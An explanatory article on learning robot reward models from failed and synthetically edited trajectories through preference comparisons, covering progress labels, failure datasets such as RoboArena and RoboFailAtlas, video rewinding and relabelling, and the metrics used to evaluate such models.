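# Learning robot rewards from failed and augmented trajectories through preferences

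## What a robot reward model learns, and why successes alone are not enough

A robot reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a video of a robot attempting a task, along with the task instruction, and scores how well the attempt is going. Engineers use the scores to train robots by trial and error and to sort good recordings from bad. Robot datasets consist mostly of people demonstrating tasks correctly, but a robot that is still learning often fails. Researchers have therefore begun to collect, edit and create recordings of failed attempts. Many train reward models on these recordings using only judgments of which of two attempts is better.

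A robot arm is told to put a cup on a plate. Its *policy* is the program that takes the latest camera images and the instruction and outputs the arm's next motion. A *rollout* is one run of the policy. A *trajectory* is the recording of one attempt, usually a video with its instruction attached.

Most policies are first trained to imitate people, who steer the arm through the task many times. The imitation is imperfect, and small errors compound. For example, if the gripper arrives a centimetre off, the cup may tilt, and the robot is then in a situation that no demonstration contained. *Reinforcement learning* can correct some of these errors. The robot tries the task and receives a number, the reward, at each step. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that led to a larger *return*, the total reward over a trajectory.

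In a simulator, a programmer can compute the reward from the exact positions of the cup and plate. On a real table, nobody has those positions, and every new task would need a new formula. A person could report success or failure at the end of each attempt, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a final success signal cannot show whether a given action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

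A reward model supplies the missing rewards. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a paper calling for more failure data, defines it as a function that takes a sequence of observations and an instruction and returns one reward per frame. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy whose rollouts score highest under that function, so the robot practises behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Researchers today usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a model pretrained on images or video together with text, and either prompt it directly or train it further on robot data.

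### Progress labels

Training needs a target number for each frame, and successful demonstrations provide one automatically. If the video of the cup reaching the plate has T frames, frame t gets the *progress label* t/T. In a 100-frame video, frame 25, where the arm closes on the cup, has progress 0.25, frame 50, where the cup is in mid-air, has 0.5, and the last frame has 1. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and t/T at each frame. It also pairs instructions with videos of unrelated tasks and sets the target for those to zero, so that the model cannot ignore the instruction.

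The label assumes that progress increases steadily with time, which is only roughly true even for a successful trajectory. If an expert pauses for ten frames to line up the gripper, the label rises by 0.1, while the release that completes the task may take two frames and raise it by only 0.02. Still, the first and last values are right, and the label mostly ranks the frames in the right order.

A failed attempt has no such anchor at the end. Suppose the arm lifts the cup by frame 40, drops it at frame 50 and fails to pick it up again by frame 100, the last frame. The formula labels that frame 1, which is wrong. Labeling every frame 0 would ignore that the robot found and lifted the cup. Holding the label at 0.5 after the drop is also questionable, because the cup now lies on its side, arguably in a worse position than at the start. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses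 nearly the same case, in which a cup slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf. It notes that the remaining progress is hard to quantify but clearly less than just before the drop. Some annotators instead give the whole trajectory a single progress score, called *partial credit*, which avoids labeling each frame but leaves open how to do so.

Leaving failures out altogether also causes a problem, because several rules fit the labels when every training video ends in success. The model could check where the cup is relative to the plate, as intended, but it could also count frames, or recognise the motion of reaching, lifting and lowering, whether or not the gripper holds anything. All three rules give much the same answers on successful videos, so low training error does not indicate which one the model has learned.

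Elapsed time alone can predict progress in robot demonstrations. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) used only the time step to predict how many repetitions of a repeated task a demonstration had completed. On 100 scripted simulator demonstrations, the prediction was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 42.3% for always guessing the most common answer. That work concerns policies with memory, and a cue in the data does not prove that a reward model relies on it. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. When they showed VLMs a video's frames in order and asked for completion percentages, the models tended to return steadily rising values regardless of the quality of the attempt.

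Their remedy, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames before asking, and keeps only the first in place as a reference. In *ReWiND*, Zhang and colleagues attach a position marker to the first frame alone, because a network with a marker on every frame could infer progress from the markers. Both measures make counting harder, but neither shows the model what a dropped cup looks like, and a model can still follow the motion rule under either. It can do so even after some training on failures. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) show a failed pour that a person had scored at 0.4, on which the score from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model trained partly on failures, rises to 0.77, apparently because of the cup's motion alone.

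Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because exploration produces behaviour that the demonstrations lack. *TimeRewarder* (2025) notes that a reward model may then overestimate failures or undervalue successes. The reward is commonly the change in predicted progress from one moment to the next. If the prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while the cup is slipping, the robot receives a reward of about 0.05 for the slip.

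### Asking which attempt is better

Almost anyone shown one video with the cup on the plate and another with the cup on the floor can say which fulfils the instruction better, without deciding whether the drop deserves a score of 0.2 or 0.5. Two trajectories labelled with such a judgement form a *preference pair*.

To train on the pair, one needs a formula that turns rewards into a predicted verdict. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of the model's rewards over the frames of trajectories A and B. Then

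P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in returns. If the successful trajectory A has return 2.0 and the drop B has 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability that A is better is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict, here −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the returns were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. Training raises R(A) and lowers R(B). The size of the gradient with respect to each return is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct verdict, so a pair that the model already orders correctly and confidently has little further effect.

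Comparing trajectories lets the model learn from failures, but it leaves parts of the reward undetermined. Adding 0.3 to the reward of every frame doesn't change the difference in returns between two trajectories of equal length, or the loss, so the comparison doesn't fix the zero point. It also doesn't fix how the reward is spread over the frames. A return of 2.0 could come from 0.02 at each of 100 frames, or from a single reward of 2.0 when the cup touches the plate. The frame in which B drops the cup could even have a positive reward, provided that B's total stays below A's. An ordering alone doesn't fix the scale either, since returns of 4.0 and 1.0 rank the pair the same way as 2.0 and 0.5.

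Reinforcement learning depends on how credit is spread across a trajectory, because the robot has to learn which action lost the cup. Nie and colleagues' main objection to whole-trajectory preferences is that such preferences don't identify these actions, and they also note that a failure can contain real progress and a success can include a stumble and a recovery. One response is to keep t/T labels on successes to set a scale and use preferences to learn from failures, as *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does.

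The approach predates its use on robot video. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which they preferred. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward function on the answers, while the policy learned from that function's current predictions. People judged less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of judging was enough to teach behaviours with no obvious reward formula, such as a backflip. The ambiguities above already appear in that paper. The researchers rescaled the rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons do not determine their offset, and noted in a footnote that the formula assumes the judge does not care when things happen within a clip.

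Christiano's method needed a person available throughout training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with T-REX, which starts from a fixed set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX cuts snippets from the ranked trajectories and trains the summed reward of the better snippet to exceed that of the worse. A single pair with a strict preference rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which demonstrations alone cannot do because any behaviour looks optimal under that reward.

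T-REX can learn a useful reward even when all the demonstrations are poor. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, scoring 221 on Breakout where the best demonstration scored 32, and it tolerated errors in about 15% of the preference pairs. However, it scored zero on Hero, and on Pong its reward favoured longer games that neither side clearly won. Learning from preferences therefore does not by itself prevent a model from rewarding elapsed time.

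A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), gives a reason why so few comparisons are needed. It considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so each preference excludes the weightings on one side of a plane. If the planes were random, each would halve the remaining possibilities on average, and seven would remove 99% of them. Real pairs are far from random, and a hundred near-identical drops would exclude little more than a single one would, so the variety of the failures matters as much as their number.

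### Kinds of failure

A *policy failure* is a failure that a policy produces while acting on its own, on hardware or in simulation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues collected theirs by running π0, a pretrained general-purpose policy, about 20 times per task on a real arm and recording the results. A *real failure* is any failure in the physical world, including both those failed rollouts and failures that a person stages. To stage one, an operator in the same study guided the arm by hand through a deliberately failed attempt, put the objects back and replayed the motion on camera.

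An *augmented failure* is made by editing or relabeling an existing recording, without running the robot again. The best-known edit is *video rewind*, from *ReWiND*, which plays a video up to some point and then runs a few frames backwards, along with their labels. If the cup video is rewound from the point where the gripper closes, the robot appears to grasp the cup and let it go.

A *generated failure* is a new trajectory deliberately made to be bad, by adding noise, scripting a simulator or prompting a video model. D-REX, the follow-up to T-REX, trains an imitation policy, injects increasing amounts of random noise into it, and ranks the noisier runs below the cleaner ones. A *synthetic failure* is either an augmented or a generated failure.

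### Measuring a reward model

Four metrics recur in this literature, and an invented example shows how they differ. In trajectory A the robot puts the cup on the plate, in B it drops the cup halfway, and in C it never grasps the cup. The table gives human partial credit for each trajectory and the final-frame scores of two reward models. One of these models is a clock that outputs t/T, the fraction of the video elapsed, for any video.

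| Trajectory | Human credit | Learned model | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cup on plate | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B: cup dropped halfway | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C: cup never grasped | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

*Value-order correlation* (VOC) measures how closely the predictions within one trajectory, normally a success, follow the order of the frames, from −1 to 1. Suppose the learned model scores five frames of A, in order, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. One neighbouring pair is out of order, so the rank correlation is 0.9. The clock gets 1.0. (Ma and colleagues defined VOC as a rank correlation, but the Robometer results use the name for Pearson's correlation, which is 0.92 here.) Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their survey and benchmark, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, that any score that rises with time passes this test.

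*Kendall's tau* compares rankings of whole trajectories, also on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The learned model correctly ranks A above B and C but wrongly ranks C above B, so its tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The clock gives all three trajectories the same score, so its tau is 0. Studies differ in the score they use to rank trajectories. The Robometer evaluation uses the final reward, while Thiruvenkadam and colleagues average the predictions over the trajectory.

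*Mean absolute error* is the average gap between predicted and true progress. It is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.27, for the learned model and 0.53 for the clock. *ROC-AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It ignores how much progress a failed attempt made. The learned model gets 1.0 because it scores A above both failures, even though it puts the failures in the wrong order. The clock gets 0.5, which is chance level. For reference, a model in *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) reaches an error of 0.086 and a ROC-AUC of 0.995 on a simulated test set.

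The most resource-intensive test is to train a robot on the reward and count its successes. Several of the studies do this with DSRL, a method from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025). DSRL leaves a pretrained policy frozen and uses reinforcement learning to choose the random noise from which that policy computes each action.

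## Collecting failures that robots actually made, and deciding how to label them

Robots often fail in laboratories, but few of those failures reach a public dataset. The people who assemble datasets remove failed attempts because an imitating policy would copy the mistakes, and Tian and colleagues see this filtering as a main cause of the shortage. They also point out that failures are harder to collect for robots than for language models. A language-model developer can generate thousands of bad answers in parallel, whereas a robot has to carry out each attempt in real time, and a bad attempt can damage the hardware. They therefore ask laboratories and companies, among other things, to stop discarding the failures that already occur during testing, debugging and routine operation.

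### Where the failures come from

Policy tests are the most convenient source of failures, because someone has to run the rollouts and judge them anyway. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested seven policies on twelve tabletop tasks with low-cost robot arms, running each policy about 30 times per task. A station with one arm and three cameras costs about $359. Of the 2,518 rollouts, 1,739 (69%) failed, and the team released them all. One operator supervised three stations at once. The team estimates that resetting the scene and scoring the result took about ten seconds per rollout, or seven hours in total, not counting time spent watching.

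Logs of robot rollouts suit preference learning best when two policies attempt the same task from the same starting position. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at seven universities. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and receives two anonymous policies. The evaluator runs them one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, gives each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in free text. The scene, lighting and camera stay nearly constant within a session, so the videos a reward model compares differ mainly in the robot's behaviour.

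The first study covered 612 comparisons. Evaluators also ran the remaining five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. RoboArena released data in August 2025 and February 2026, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists a July 2026 release with 3,883 sessions and 10,783 rollouts. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, reported evidence of manipulation in June. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to compare policies often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Anyone training on these sessions should check the logs for manipulation and for missing rollouts, since evaluators may not have skipped them at random.

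RoboColosseum may become a larger source of robot failures. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the project, which is partnered with Hugging Face, a host of models and datasets. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation on more than 100 robots and to publish every rollout, including the failures.

Researchers can also stage failures, which lets them choose which kinds to collect. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) describes a dataset that includes 4,545 failed trajectories from a real two-armed robot. People controlled the robot in 4,995 of the dataset's 5,202 trajectories, and π0.5, a successor to π0, produced the other 207. People therefore produced at least 95% of the failures, and a person's failed grasp may not look much like a policy's.

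Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 9,440 failures for *RoboFAC*, only 480 of them from a real arm, again under human control. They generated the other 8,960 in a simulator by replacing the code for selected stages of a scripted expert with a faulty version. The robot then skips a step, picks the wrong object, reaches the wrong position or orientation, grips too loosely, or acts at the wrong time. These failures have accurate labels because the programmer chose the error.

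Ye and colleagues trained a VLM on the simulated part of the data to answer questions about robot videos, such as whether the task failed, at which step and why. It scored between 82 and 85 out of 100 on the simulated task groups and 69 on real videos. On the real videos, GPT-4o scored 66 and the same VLM before training scored 51, so a good part of the training carried over. However, general-purpose models remained slightly better at detecting failure in real videos, which is the ability a reward model needs first. The trained model was more useful for suggesting corrections to a policy. On four real tasks, its suggestions raised success within five attempts from 47.5% to 61.25%, compared with 56.25% for GPT-4o's suggestions.

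### What each kind of label teaches

The table lists five kinds of label, from least to most effort to produce. It applies each to the trajectory in which the robot lifts the cup, drops it at frame 50 and fails to pick it up again.

| Label | Entry for the dropped cup | What a reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Failure | The attempt ranks below any success |
| Ordering | Better than never grasping the cup | How failures rank against each other |
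| Partial credit | 0.4 | Roughly how far apart two attempts are |
| Frame-by-frame progress | 0.5 at frame 49, 0 at frame 60 | When the robot gained and lost progress |
| Event description | Frame 50: grasp lost, retry failed | What went wrong and whether the robot recovered |

Labeling success can take almost no human effort. Armnet, which runs the arms behind *ArmnetBench*, offers a task in which the robot presses buttons on an instrumented panel. The panel registers success automatically, and the buttons spring back, so nobody has to reset the scene.

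On most tasks a person decides whether the robot succeeded, and the label can depend on when that person stops the robot. *ArmnetBench v0.1* set no fixed time limits, so one operator might have ended a slow attempt that another would have let finish. Operators could also mark a rollout as "suboptimal" if the robot reached the goal but finished poorly, but they did so for only 3.5% of rollouts, so the labels are nearly binary. Simulators can also mislabel runs. *RoboFailAtlas* includes one that the simulator counts as a success although the final view shows the bread still in the gripper.

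Binary labels still produce many preference pairs. π0.5 folded a towel successfully in 21 of 30 attempts, and pairing each success with each failure gives 21 × 9 = 189 pairs. None of these pairs ranks one failure above another, so the model never learns that dropping the cup halfway is better than not touching it.

Direct comparisons can capture differences that progress scores miss. In 11% of the RoboArena comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, either because the scores were equal or because the other policy scored higher. In one session, both policies picked up a cup that they should have pushed, and the evaluator preferred the one that then returned to its starting pose over the one that kept grabbing the cup. In another, both policies moved a mouse to the right place, but one dropped it on the way.

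Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what counted as better, and some favoured fast or decisive movement. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to reward speed as well as carrying out the instruction. Researchers who don't want this need to ask annotators a narrower question.

Forcing a choice between nearly equal attempts also causes trouble. Once annotators have marked A as better, training can always reduce the Bradley-Terry loss by pushing the returns further apart, however small the real difference. A simple remedy is to treat a tie as half a win for each side. If p is the predicted probability that A wins, the loss becomes

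−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 0.96 at p = 0.82, so training moves the two returns closer together. To rank policies, Atreya and colleagues use a more elaborate version that gives a tie its own probability.

Partial credit lets researchers compare attempts from different sessions if the annotators use the scale in the same way and share a definition of progress. RoboArena scores the policy's *maximum* progress, so lifting a cup and dropping it scores the same as lifting it and holding it. An annotator who scores the final state would give the dropped cup less. If researchers merge datasets that follow different rules, the model receives contradictory targets for the same behaviour.

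Tian and colleagues tested how much more detailed information about failures helps GVL, the method that asks a VLM to score shuffled frames. They put examples of failure in the prompt, without retraining the model, and compared its rankings of RoboArena rollouts with human rankings. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where a failure is easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose only when the examples also included a reward for every frame, and the gain was about 10%.

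To get those frame rewards without writing them by hand, the researchers sampled ten reward sequences from GVL for each pair of rollouts and kept one whose totals agreed with the human preference. Human preferences can therefore help select frame rewards, which take more effort to label directly. The examples came from the same tasks as the test rollouts, though, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

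### Labelling progress and failure events in RoboFailAtlas

*RoboFailAtlas*, released in November 2026, applies the two most expensive kinds of label on a large scale. Its 124,354 trajectories come from π0.5 acting on its own in two simulators, so the failures are the policy's own but did not happen on real robots. About 70% of the trajectories are failures, with rates of 56% in RoboTwin and 95% in RoboDojo. All 29,500 trajectories with detailed labels come from RoboTwin, where the team selected about 600 for each of 50 tasks.

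To measure progress, the team divides each task into P phases and each phase p into N_p steps. At up to 16 moments in a trajectory, Google's Gemini model examines the frames so far and lists the steps that the robot has completed and not undone. If C_p,t is the set of such steps in phase p at time t, a program computes

A_t = (1/P) × Σ_p |C_p,t| / N_p.

Passing a block from one arm to the other has four phases. The first arm takes hold of the block, presents it, and hands it over, and the second arm puts it down. The handover has two steps: the second arm grips the block, and the transfer becomes stable. If the second arm has gripped the block but the transfer isn't yet stable, progress is (1 + 1 + ½ + 0)/4 = 0.625.

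The robot keeps its credit when it releases an object normally, but it loses credit for any steps that are undone when an object falls. In one trajectory, a microphone falls after the handover, and progress drops from 1 at frame 440 to 0 at frame 480. The formula therefore gives a sensible target for failures, but it needs a hand-written template for every task. The weights are somewhat arbitrary because every phase counts equally, however hard it is. A run that places two blocks side by side without stacking them ends at 0.75, so the dataset stores the simulator's success label separately.

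An event description records when something went wrong, what the robot was doing, which of 36 failure types applies, which conditions remained unmet and whether the robot recovered. The types are fairly specific, so failing to establish a grasp is a different type from losing one. The 20,512 failed trajectories contain 26,843 events, and another 379 successful trajectories contain at least one local failure, which a binary label would not record.

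Gemini drafted these descriptions as well. Software checked them, and people reviewed and corrected the doubtful cases. On an audited subset, human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and Gemini's labels had 82.2% agreement with the final human reference, measured as the average overlap between the two sets of failure labels. If the reference lists a slip and a misplaced object and Gemini lists only the slip, the trajectory scores ½. Two empty sets count as full agreement, so any clean successes in the subset raise the average.

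The resulting reward model identifies failure types in the test set with an F1 score of 0.94, which accounts for both missed and false labels. The test labels come from the same annotation process as the training labels, so this score may look better than the agreement between Gemini and people partly because the model learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Ye and colleagues also report high agreement among annotators who rated the quality of each sample on a four-level scale (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This doesn't measure how often people name the same error.

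### Turning the labels into a reward

The *RoboFailAtlas* method learns from failures without preferences. A VLM learns directly from the labels to predict progress Â, the probability of final success T̂, and the failure events. The team then freezes it and trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each block of up to 50 actions, the policy receives

r_k = Â_k − Â_(k−1) + d_k T̂_k − p_type − d_k p_outcome,

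where d_k is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before it. The penalty p_type applies when the model has predicted a failure type with a score of at least 0.8 at two consecutive checks. It costs 0.025 times the score, and each type counts only once per attempt. The penalty p_outcome applies at the end, if a required condition appears unmet and predicted success is below 0.8.

Suppose an attempt starts at zero progress and ends at 0.5, with T̂ = 0.1. Without discounting, the changes in progress add up to 0.5, so the total before penalties is 0.6. A failure type with a score of 0.9 subtracts 0.0225, and an unmet condition with a score of 0.9 subtracts 0.05 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.0405, which leaves a return of about 0.54. The two penalties together can never exceed 0.15, which limits how much a false alarm can lower the return.

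The team compared rewards on five simulated tasks, with 100 test scenes each.

| Reward used to train the policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Predicted final success only | 38.6% |
| Predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| Simulator's own success signal | 40.8% |
| Progress, success and failure penalties | 50.6% |

The full reward outperformed a reward based only on progress and success by 10.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of 26.5%. The success-only model, trained on 118,354 trajectories, separated successes from failures almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.997), but the policy trained with it barely improved. Classifying finished attempts accurately was evidently not enough to identify which actions the policy should change.

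The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Two tasks, pressing a stapler and adjusting a bottle, account for about 80% of the average gain over the simulator's signal. With the full reward, those tasks also trained the longest, for 50 and 100 rounds, compared with 20 for each of the others. The policies used a single training seed. The full reward came from a model trained on event labels, while the progress-and-success reward came from a separate model trained without them, so comparing the two rewards can't isolate the effect of the penalties. Better progress estimates are unlikely to explain the difference, since learning the event labels slightly increased the average progress error, from 0.086 to 0.096.

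The team also used event descriptions outside the reward, to find the kinds of action that π0.5 performed badly. They then gave it extra training on matching segments of successful demonstrations. Average success reached 46.2%, compared with 39.6% when the segments were chosen at random, although performance on one of the five tasks got worse. The labelling required task templates, a failure taxonomy, more than 460,000 progress assessments and human review. Some labels are still missing, and recovery is known for only 62% of the test trajectories.

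Covering more tasks with the same number of trajectories can also increase error on the tasks already covered. When the team spread 4,739 training trajectories over 50 tasks instead of 10, the progress error across all 50 fell from 0.176 to 0.126, but on the original ten it rose from 0.120 to 0.139 because each task had fewer examples.

### Checks before training

The first thing to check is whether the recording software saves failed episodes, with their instructions and all camera views. Annotators also need a way to enter "tie" and "unknown". *RoboFailAtlas* leaves each unknown field out of the training loss but keeps the others, so the model can still learn about progress from a trajectory whose recovery is unclear.

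Recordings of successes and failures should be trimmed by the same rule. *ArmnetBench v0.1* trims idle frames from the end of rollouts that reached the goal, but not from failures. A reward model trained on those videos could learn that a motionless ending means failure, regardless of what happened to the object. Trimming both kinds of rollout removes this clue, though the video should continue long enough after the release to show whether the object stays in place.

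Each episode also needs a record of who or what controlled the robot. No policy in *ArmnetBench* cleanly succeeded at pushing a cable into its holder, so every clean success on that task comes from a human operator. A model could rank these successes above the policies' failures by distinguishing human from automatic motion, without learning to recognize success. Camera position can also indicate which policy was running. At one station, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct 2, which succeeded in 19% of its rollouts overall, compared with 48% for π0.5. If each record names the policy, researchers can pair successes with failures from the same policy and keep all of another policy's rollouts for testing.

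## Making failures by editing recordings of success

A laboratory with thousands of recordings of successful attempts can edit them into examples of failure without running a robot. The table shows four common edits applied to a video of an arm putting a cup on a plate.

| Edit | Input | Operation | Label | Failure it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video rewind | One successful video | Play it up to some frame, then run it backwards | Progress rises, then falls | Dropping the cup or undoing a step |
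| Clipping | One successful video | End it early | Partial progress | Stalling or running out of time |
| Relabelling | One successful video | Keep the frames and write a new instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf" | None or partial progress | Using the wrong object or place |
| Cross-task pairing | Two successful videos of different tasks | Attach the instruction of one to the frames of the other | No progress | Doing a different task |

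### Rewinding a video

To rewind a video of T frames, a program picks a frame i at random, keeps frames 1 to i, and adds the k frames before i in reverse order. It discards everything after i. Each repeated frame takes the same progress label that it had the first time. Here is an eight-frame video played forward to frame 8 and back to frame 4, so that i = 8 and k = 4:

| Frame shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
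|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress target | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

In the added frames, the gripper returns to the plate, closes on the cup and lifts it off again. A model that only counts frames would raise its prediction by 0.125 per frame until it reached 1, then stay there. It would fit the original video perfectly, but its squared errors on the four added frames would total 0.125² + 0.25² + 0.375² + 0.5², or about 0.47.

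In *ReWiND*, Zhang and colleagues train on these squared errors. For a rewound video the loss is

Σ (t = 1 to i) [R(o₁…o_t) − t/T]² + Σ (t = 1 to k) [R(o₁…o_i, o_(i−1)…o_(i−t)) − (i−t)/T]²,

where R is the predicted progress after the frames in brackets, given the instruction. The rest of the loss covers unedited videos and videos of unrelated tasks. No term compares two trajectories, so ReWiND learns by regression and not from preferences. It was Liang and colleagues who later turned rewound videos into preference pairs, for Robometer.

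The ReWiND reward model is a small transformer on top of frozen image and text encoders. For tests in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the team trained it on five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks. They added about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of demonstrations from many laboratories. They also used a language model to reword the Meta-World task instructions. The program rewound each training video with 80% probability. In a tenth of the rewound videos, it reversed only the last three frames to imitate attempts that nearly succeed.

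Rewinding helped the model rank policy failures. On 17 Meta-World tasks that were not in the training demonstrations, the team compared failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts. The rank correlation between reward and outcome was 0.82 for the full model and 0.56 for a model trained without rewinding. Leaving out the reworded instructions lowered the correlation almost as much, to 0.62, so rewinding accounts for only part of the result. A variant with a position marker on every frame made predictions that followed time more closely than the full model's on successful videos of new tasks (0.85 versus 0.79), but it ranked rollouts less well (0.71 versus 0.82).

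The team then used the reward to train policies. At each step the robot received the predicted progress, plus a large bonus when it succeeded. After 100,000 steps on eight new simulated tasks, the average success rate (excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results) was 79%, about twice that achieved with the best competing reward model. Policies trained with only the success bonus had success rates near zero, so the bonus alone can't explain the improvement.

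On a low-cost two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the competing reward model, it rose only from 8% to 10%. Three of the five tasks involved clutter, a spatial arrangement or an instruction that was not in the training data. A person reported successes and reset the scene. The method did not help policies that confidently performed the wrong task. The team did not train a policy on a reward model without rewinding, so the evidence for rewinding comes from the rankings.

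### Cutting a video short or changing the instruction

A program clips a video by ending it at a chosen fraction of its length and keeping the same instruction. Clipping is useful for a model that gives a whole attempt a single score, but it is unnecessary for ReWiND, whose model already scores every opening segment of a video.

Cross-task pairing also takes little effort. ReWiND pairs a video with a mismatched instruction 20% of the time and sets the target to zero at every frame. Robometer does the same to the mismatched video and also marks the matching one as better. However, the contrast is often too easy, because a model can detect the mismatch from the objects alone, as when a video of a towel is paired with "put the cup on the plate". Relabelling can produce a harder example, in which the instruction names the right cup but a different destination.

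*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) combines relabelling with clipping on a large scale to turn successes into failures. The approach is called "inverse-HER" because it reverses hindsight experience replay (HER), which turns a failed attempt into a success by replacing its goal with one that the robot happened to reach.

Its reward model scores a recording of a complete attempt from 1 to 5, based on the final state. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, and 2 means a small but insufficient change. 3 means good progress with one major requirement or several requirements unmet, 4 means a single minor requirement is unmet, and 5 means complete success. The team chose five levels after tests in a simulator. Policies trained on a learned five-level score did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's own reward, while a learned success-or-failure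 reward did much worse. A continuous score worked equally well, but people find five levels easier to apply consistently.

The relabelling process has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans commands for scores 1 to 4, so that the video comes closer to fulfilling each one than the one before.
3. A small Qwen3 language model writes one command for each score.
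4. GPT-5 mini checks the whole set. If the commands are inconsistent, the process starts again.

For a video in which a robot puts a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" would get partial credit because the robot moved the pepper. "Clean the pot on the stove" would get a score of 1.

### How edits produce false labels

Suppose the instruction is to pick up a cup and put it back down. Halfway through the video, the cup is at its highest point and the progress label is 0.5. Rewinding the video from there shows the arm lowering the cup to the table, as instructed, but the label falls towards zero. Stirring causes a similar problem because it looks much the same in reverse.

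Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rewound videos are physically implausible. For example, water might fly out of a glass and back into the jug. They expect this to do no harm because the robot will never produce such a scene. That reasoning doesn't cover the lowered cup, a scene the robot may well produce. Rewinding also leaves out many failures that robots make, as Thiruvenkadam and colleagues point out.

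A clipped recording can still show a success if the operator kept recording after the task was done. While preparing the Robometer data, Liang and colleagues inspected ten trajectories from each source and usually placed the end of the task at 80–95% of the recording. If the cup is on the plate by frame 85 of 100, a clip that ends at frame 90 shows a success, even if it is labeled a failure. Reversing the last ten frames doesn't create a failure either, because the arm withdraws and comes back while the cup stays on the plate.

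Liang and colleagues spent about two minutes per source marking where the task ends. This helps, but they set each threshold at the point by which 90% of the inspected trajectories were complete. In most videos the task therefore ends before the threshold, so a clip that stops just short of it can still show a finished task.

A video paired with another task's instruction can still satisfy that instruction. For example, ReWiND's real-robot tasks include "open the green trash bin" and "throw the banana away in the green trash bin". If the bin starts closed, a video of the second task also shows the robot completing the first, so a target of zero is wrong. Such pairs should be rare among the roughly 59,000 instructions in the Open X-Embodiment data, but they are more likely in a set of 20 tasks recorded at one table.

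The robot in a relabelled recording may still partly fulfil the new instruction. If the new instruction is to put the cup on the shelf and the robot puts it on the plate, it has still found and lifted the right cup. RoboReward's middle scores can give partial credit, but someone has to decide how much the attempt deserves.

Lee and colleagues therefore have GPT-5 mini check every relabelled or clipped example before they use it. The model receives one frame per second, including the last frame, along with the instruction and the proposed score. It rejects the example if the score doesn't fit the definitions, if the instruction misnames an important object, or if the video doesn't show enough to judge. For example, a clip in which the cup is already on the plate should fail this check if its score is 3.

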